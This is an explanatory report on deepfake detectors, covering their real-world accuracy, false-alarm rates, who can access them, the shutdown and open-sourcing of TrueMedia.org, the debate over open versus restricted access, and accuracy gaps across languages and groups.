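Deepfake detectors look for traces of AI in the picture or sound itself, which may be the only technical evidence when a suspicious file carries no watermark or signed record. Banks and governments can buy detectors, some journalists and fact-checkers get good ones free, and everyone else has to choose among public tools of uneven quality. Free access helps less than it might because detectors often fail on new kinds of fakes and few people know when to distrust a result.

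### How a detector learns and fails

To build a deepfake detector, developers collect thousands of genuine and fake files and label each one. They run the files through a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, and training software gradually changes those numbers until fakes tend to get high scores and genuine files low ones. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it.

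Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it may respond to distortions around a swapped face, unnatural frequencies in a voice, or an irrelevant difference between the two sets of files. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that differences in compression and resolution gave detectors such shortcuts in GenImage, a collection of millions of images that researchers use for testing.

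*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors outside the laboratory, on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. It compared them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Nine free detectors scored between 0.87 and 1 on the test sets from their developers' own papers, but none scored above 0.63 on the 2024 material.

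Two video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from newer systems such as OpenAI's Sora. Accuracy also fell by 31% on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Music, which fakers often add to cloned voices, lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, even after the researchers had trained them further.

Platforms and messaging apps compress uploads, which can erase the fine detail that detectors rely on. *Overview of TRIED*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, describes a case in which experts couldn't decide whether a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures was genuine, because the recording was poor and had music in the background. Many advanced detectors also need a human face. Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces* describes how this limited several forensic teams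 in June 2025, when they examined a manipulated video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison.

Newer tests show the same weakness. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) used more than 50,000 clips, including fakes from TikTok and YouTube, and found that detectors with near-perfect scores on an older test set did far worse. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) ran twelve detectors on 10,000 images that included recent AI output. The best had an AUC of 0.62, and five did worse than guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. Some of these detectors were trained on images from a much older generator, so the result shows how quickly detectors become outdated rather than how well the best current ones perform.

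Commercial detectors did better in the 2024 test, but none reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers estimated that trained analysts could at least match.

| Medium | Best commercial detector | Best free detector after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 75% |
| Audio | 89% | 86% |
| Images | 82% | 69% |

The audio figures probably overstate the commercial tools' accuracy, since the researchers used some commercial detectors to help label the recordings. The small gaps for video and audio suggest that the companies' advantage comes mainly from more recent training data. The gap for images has since narrowed too. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes simple detectors, built on general-purpose image models, that perform nearly as well as the commercial ones on the same images.

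### One million videos

Suppose a platform runs a detector over one million videos, of which 1,000 are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine videos.

| | Fake videos | Genuine videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need almost 700 hours. Genuine videos produce a larger share of the alarms than in the earlier example with 100,000 videos because fakes are five times rarer here, not because the detector is worse.

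Raising the threshold doesn't fix a weak detector. In the LAION-Mobile test, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes when it wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine images. At those rates, a platform with 1,000 fakes among a million images would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine images.

The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a clip. If a newsroom checks 1,000 doubtful clips and half are fake, the detector flags 475 fakes and ten genuine clips, so 98% of the clips it flags are fake. It still misses 25 fakes, about one in twenty of the clips it passes as genuine. This is an argument for giving detectors to people who check single files, such as journalists and victims, and against letting platforms delete videos based only on a detector's result.

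### Interpreting a result

Many tools give a percentage score that reflects how closely a file resembles the fakes in the training set. Users tend to read a score of 97% as a 97% chance that the video is fake, but the true chance also depends on how common fakes are among the files that people check.

Detection tools can also disagree. In September 2026, Indian fact-checkers examined a video shared as footage of the Nepal floods. Three tools rated it AI-made with 90%, 97% and 99% confidence, but on a fourth service, which runs eight detectors, four cleared it and three flagged it, according to The Quint's *AI-Generated Video of Flood Park Shared as Real Visuals of Nepal Floods*. The fact-checkers had also noticed that some people in the video lacked distinct facial features, which supported the first three results. Someone who had used only the fourth service might have concluded that the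 video was real.

A trained person can also explain why a detector flagged a video. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that was evidence in a court case against protesters. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that the detector had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle drawn to point out a detail. If the court had accepted the result without an expert, it might have treated ordinary editing as forgery.

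In a third of their cases, the experts whom WITNESS consults used methods besides detectors, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts that spread a file. A Spanish linguist recognised speech rhythms and grammar that helped to confirm a recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales. But experts who don't know a speaker's language have to rely on the software and can't easily spot its mistakes. Some experts chose not to watch one extremely graphic video, and the tools happened to agree.

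CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Princeton and New York University, warns newsrooms not to treat detection tools as final judges of what is real. A newsroom can follow this advice if it has someone to do the additional checks, but a teacher who gets a result of "62% likely AI" probably has no one to do them.

### Who can get a detector

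| User | What they can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, government agencies and other large customers | Commercial detectors and support | A contract |
| Selected newsrooms | Free or limited use of a detector | Proof of working for a news organisation |
| Fact-checkers, journalists and human rights defenders | Analysis by experts through WITNESS | Capacity to take the case |
| Anyone | Free public detectors | None, but results are less reliable |

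Price limits even researchers' access. Chandra and colleagues couldn't afford to run all 22 commercial models on their whole collection, so they tested each on a sample and ran only the top three for each medium on the rest. Their contracts also prevented them from saying which results belonged to which company. A small newsroom can learn from the study that the best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time, but not which company sells it.

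Some suppliers make exceptions for the press. Northwestern University's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024) explains that journalists had to apply for the university's free detection service, launched that year, from a work email address at a verified news organisation. The rule is easy to check, but it excludes freelancers without such an address. Resemble AI's *Press Access Tier* offers an outlet 90 scans a month for up to three people. That is enough for three files a day, though an outlet could use them all in one election weekend.

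WITNESS provides expert judgement as well as software. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which started in March 2023, passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders to forensic specialists. The specialists run their own tools, and WITNESS turns their findings into an explanation that non-experts can use. In Mexico, journalists tested a genuine photo and a deepfake on several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that wrongly flagged the genuine photo as manipulated. The force's specialists identified the deepfake (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*).

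WITNESS found that even these specialists got no reliable result from detection tools in 36% of its cases. The overview doesn't state how many cases there were. The share would probably be lower for everyday fakes, because the force takes on some of the hardest cases. Most cases (64%) involved audio, which is often noisy and compressed.

The force can't accept everyone who needs help. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, which invited new members, made expansion depend on money and on the specialists' capacity. In September 2026 the organisation set up its first regional force, in Brazil, before the country's October elections (WITNESS's *Reality Check*). The Deepfakes Analysis Unit in India offers similar help to fact-checkers there and in other countries. When the Philippine outlet VERA Files asked it about an AI-made clip of a dam collapse, the unit used five tools and then examined the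 clip by hand (VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did not cause Nepal-Tibet flood*).

These services are likely to examine the fake of the member of parliament that is spreading before a vote, because journalists will ask about it. The teacher would first have to interest a journalist or a fact-checker in the racist-insult video. Otherwise, the teacher can use free public tools such as DeepFake-o-meter, a university website that lets people try several research detectors and warns that the results may be inaccurate. The teacher can attach a result to a complaint, but a platform could reasonably refuse to rely on it.

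### What happened to TrueMedia.org

For a few months in 2024, the public had a better free option, TrueMedia.org. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had run the Allen Institute for AI, founded the nonprofit to help people check political deepfakes. It combined six detectors of its own with tools from commercial partners. Media organisations gained access in April and the public in September. Users could upload a file or paste a link, and some could tag the service's bot on X. According to GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*, about 15 employees, volunteers and interns ran it with money from a foundation set up by the Uber co-founder Garrett Camp.

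TrueMedia.org analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and recordings in less than a year. It closed the service in January 2025. Etzioni said high running costs had contributed to the decision, and that the organisation had always planned the service as a project for 2024. He had considered raising more money or turning it into a business, but thought a business wouldn't fit the organisation's charter. He also admitted that the "tsunami of disinformation" he had feared hadn't come, though he still thought society was unprepared for one.

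Two weeks after the closure, TrueMedia.org published its code so that others could run and change it. The release included the website, the X bot and detectors for images, video and audio, according to *Open source release* (2025). Users of the old website couldn't simply switch to this code, because someone has to install it, pay for computers and keep training the detectors on new fakes. TrueMedia.org also had no right to release its commercial partners' detectors.

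Georgetown University took over the project later in 2025. Anyone could use the service in 2024, but the university is relaunching it as a closed beta, open only to people it admits from a waiting list. Its code is free. As of October 2026, the service could check images and audio but not yet video, according to TrueMedia's *Tools*. The university says a human reviews every decision a model makes, which makes results more useful but limits how many files the service can handle.

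TrueMedia.org's old terms were another barrier for victims. Under them, anything users shared would not be private, and the organisation and its partners could use it in many ways. Files from users later became part of the 2024 test collection. This was a sensible way to gather political fakes, but a teacher depicted in a sexual one would have had good reason not to upload it.

### The detection dilemma

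The main argument for limiting access comes from Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, who consulted ten people from the media, technology companies, research and human rights work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups need detectors, and detectors held only by the largest companies don't help them.
2. Anyone who can use a detector can learn from its answers which fakes it misses. Someone who has a copy of the trained model can learn even more, and developers can use it to improve a generator.
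3. People who make harmful fakes will use this information, or benefit when others publish it.
4. Therefore, the more accessible a detector becomes, the sooner it stops working.

The second step is the most important. Unlimited access is risky because even if a detector catches 99.9% of the altered versions of a fake, a faker who keeps submitting new versions will need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one past it. The risk therefore depends on how many attempts a tool allows and how much it reveals about how it works.

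| How developers share the detector | What an evader can learn |
|---|---|
| They publish the trained model | Everything, including how it scores any file |
| They allow unlimited checks | Which versions of a fake pass |
| They publish the design but not the trained model | The method, which only skilled groups can rebuild |
| They admit approved users and limit their checks | Little, unless someone steals or shares an account |
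| They keep it secret | Almost nothing, until someone acts visibly on its results |

Leibowicz and colleagues proposed something between full openness and secrecy. A few trusted organisations would use the strongest detectors, and only for content that could affect millions of people. Civil society groups would get weaker versions with limits on use. They would vet their contacts for access and receive money to train them. If a file seemed dangerous enough, a group could pass it to someone with a better detector. To stop the groups from becoming too exclusive, funders would encourage them to admit as many people as possible. Funders could also withdraw access from groups that vetted badly.

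The paper raises two objections to its own proposal. Too much secrecy would slow research and leave most defenders with outdated tools. Stakeholders in poorer countries might also get little access if nobody paid for organisations there to vet and train users. A third objection is that the proposal ranks cases by how many people a fake could affect. The pupil's case is devastating but affects one person, so it would stay at the bottom of the chain. Yet the school bully in the paper's own example, who only wants a few hours of fun before a platform removes the fake, is the kind of faker least likely to test a detector thousands of times.

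Later evidence supports parts of the argument. The 2024 test showed that detectors lose most of their power when generators change, even if nobody is trying to beat a particular detector. anlen and Wojciak add that simple changes, such as lowering an image's resolution, have made public detectors reverse their verdicts. Secrecy prevents neither problem and seems to bring little advantage by itself, since free models performed nearly as well as the commercial ones after training on recent files.

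None of this disproves the second step. The tests used fakes already circulating and didn't measure what happens when someone spends weeks adapting a fake to one detector. TrueMedia.org might have provided a test, but it was open to the public for only about four months, and Etzioni gave cost rather than evasion as a reason for closing it. The size of the effect in practice is unknown.

The warning about unequal access has proved more accurate. According to WITNESS, frontline journalists and civil society groups rarely have the advanced tools that resolved the Mexican case. WITNESS and the press programmes offer graded access, but it lacks the funding that the proposal called for.

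A daily limit on checks may be fairer than requiring a press card. A victim usually needs to check one or two files, while a faker probing a detector needs hundreds of attempts to learn how to evade it. At ten checks a day, about the limit for finding watermarks in Google's Gemini app, 1,000 attempts would take 100 days. Fakers could open many accounts, so a service would also have to watch for unusual patterns of use.

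### Unequal accuracy

Access to a detector also helps people less if their faces, voices or languages were scarce in its training data. The clearest evidence concerns language. *SpeechFake* (2025) describes detectors that were trained only on English and Chinese speech and then tested on 46 languages. They did noticeably worse on the languages they weren't trained on, particularly French and Hindi, even though the fakes came from generators represented in the training data. A detector built on a model pretrained on many languages did better.

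The gap was even larger for recordings in which a faker replaces only part of what someone said. The best system in *HQ-MPSD* (2025) had an error rate of 0.29% on English, but every system did considerably worse on seven other languages. In *AT-ADD* (2026), which covered 58 languages, the five leading systems averaged 81.7% on languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8% on those with at least 1,000. The top system scored 90.2% and 91.8%, so developers can largely close this gap.

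More training data doesn't guarantee good results, though. All five detectors in *VietPrism* (2026) had some Vietnamese in their training data, yet they made many more errors than the best detectors make on English. Dialects may add to the difficulty. In WITNESS's 2025 cases, experts blamed gaps in training data for weak results on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Studies of rarer languages often rest on few recordings, a limitation *ML-ITW* (2026) notes in its own social media collection. That study found large drops in accuracy on real posts, where compression, new speakers and unfamiliar languages occur together. *BabelFake* (2026) tested detectors on video with sound in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish and found no language that was consistently harder or easier across detectors, which suggests that which languages cause trouble depends on each detector's design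 and training data.

The findings on faces are more mixed. *FYC* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of genuine videos of women and 7.7% of those of men. If a platform removed everything this detector flagged, it would take down genuine videos of women at almost twice the rate of those of men. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour in images, but suspected that their detectors performed too poorly on everyone for a difference to show.

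Developers can reduce these gaps during training. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a method that repeatedly looks for the groups a detector handles worst and trains it to rely on signs that work for all of them. On more than a million images covering six combinations of gender and skin tone, the resulting detector wrongly flagged under 2.5% of genuine images and had smaller gaps between groups than ten other detectors. These are laboratory results, and such scores can fall a long way on real posts, as the 2024 test showed.

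Poor file quality and unequal training can together make a video harder to assess. WITNESS's specialists had trouble with a video of a Ghanaian politician because of both heavy compression and the politician's darker skin. I found no large study comparing detectors by country, so the regional evidence comes mainly from WITNESS's cases. Of these, 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America.

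Fame also affects accuracy, because some of the most useful methods compare a recording with verified samples of the same person. An actor has hours of clear speech in films and interviews, and a politician has speeches, but the teacher may have no public recordings. WITNESS reports that such a method failed for a local journalist in Venezuela for this reason. The teacher could record new samples, but only if the analyst asked for them. The face matching in platforms' likeness detection tools avoids this problem by collecting a selfie when people enrol.

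WITNESS drew on these cases for its TRIED benchmark, published in 2025. The benchmark is a checklist and, unlike the test sets above, doesn't score detectors. Its six parts are whether a tool works on real-world files, explains its results, is accessible to its intended users, treats groups fairly, stays up to date and fits into a wider checking process. The questions cover price, offline use and what happens to uploaded files. WITNESS also wants governments and large companies to subsidise detectors for journalists and human rights groups.

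WITNESS's benchmark takes a middle position on the detection dilemma, asking developers to explain what a detector can analyse and where it fails, but advising against publishing source code or the exact patterns it looks for. TrueMedia.org did publish its code, and Georgetown advertises open technology as a reason to trust the service. Withholding these details protects a detector for longer, while publishing the code lets outsiders find its weaknesses and lets another group keep it running if funding ends.

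TRIED also asks developers to plan for a detector's retirement and to withdraw it from public use once they stop updating it. This would leave people with fewer free tools, but it would also remove some that mistake new fakes for real content because they were trained only on older fakes.
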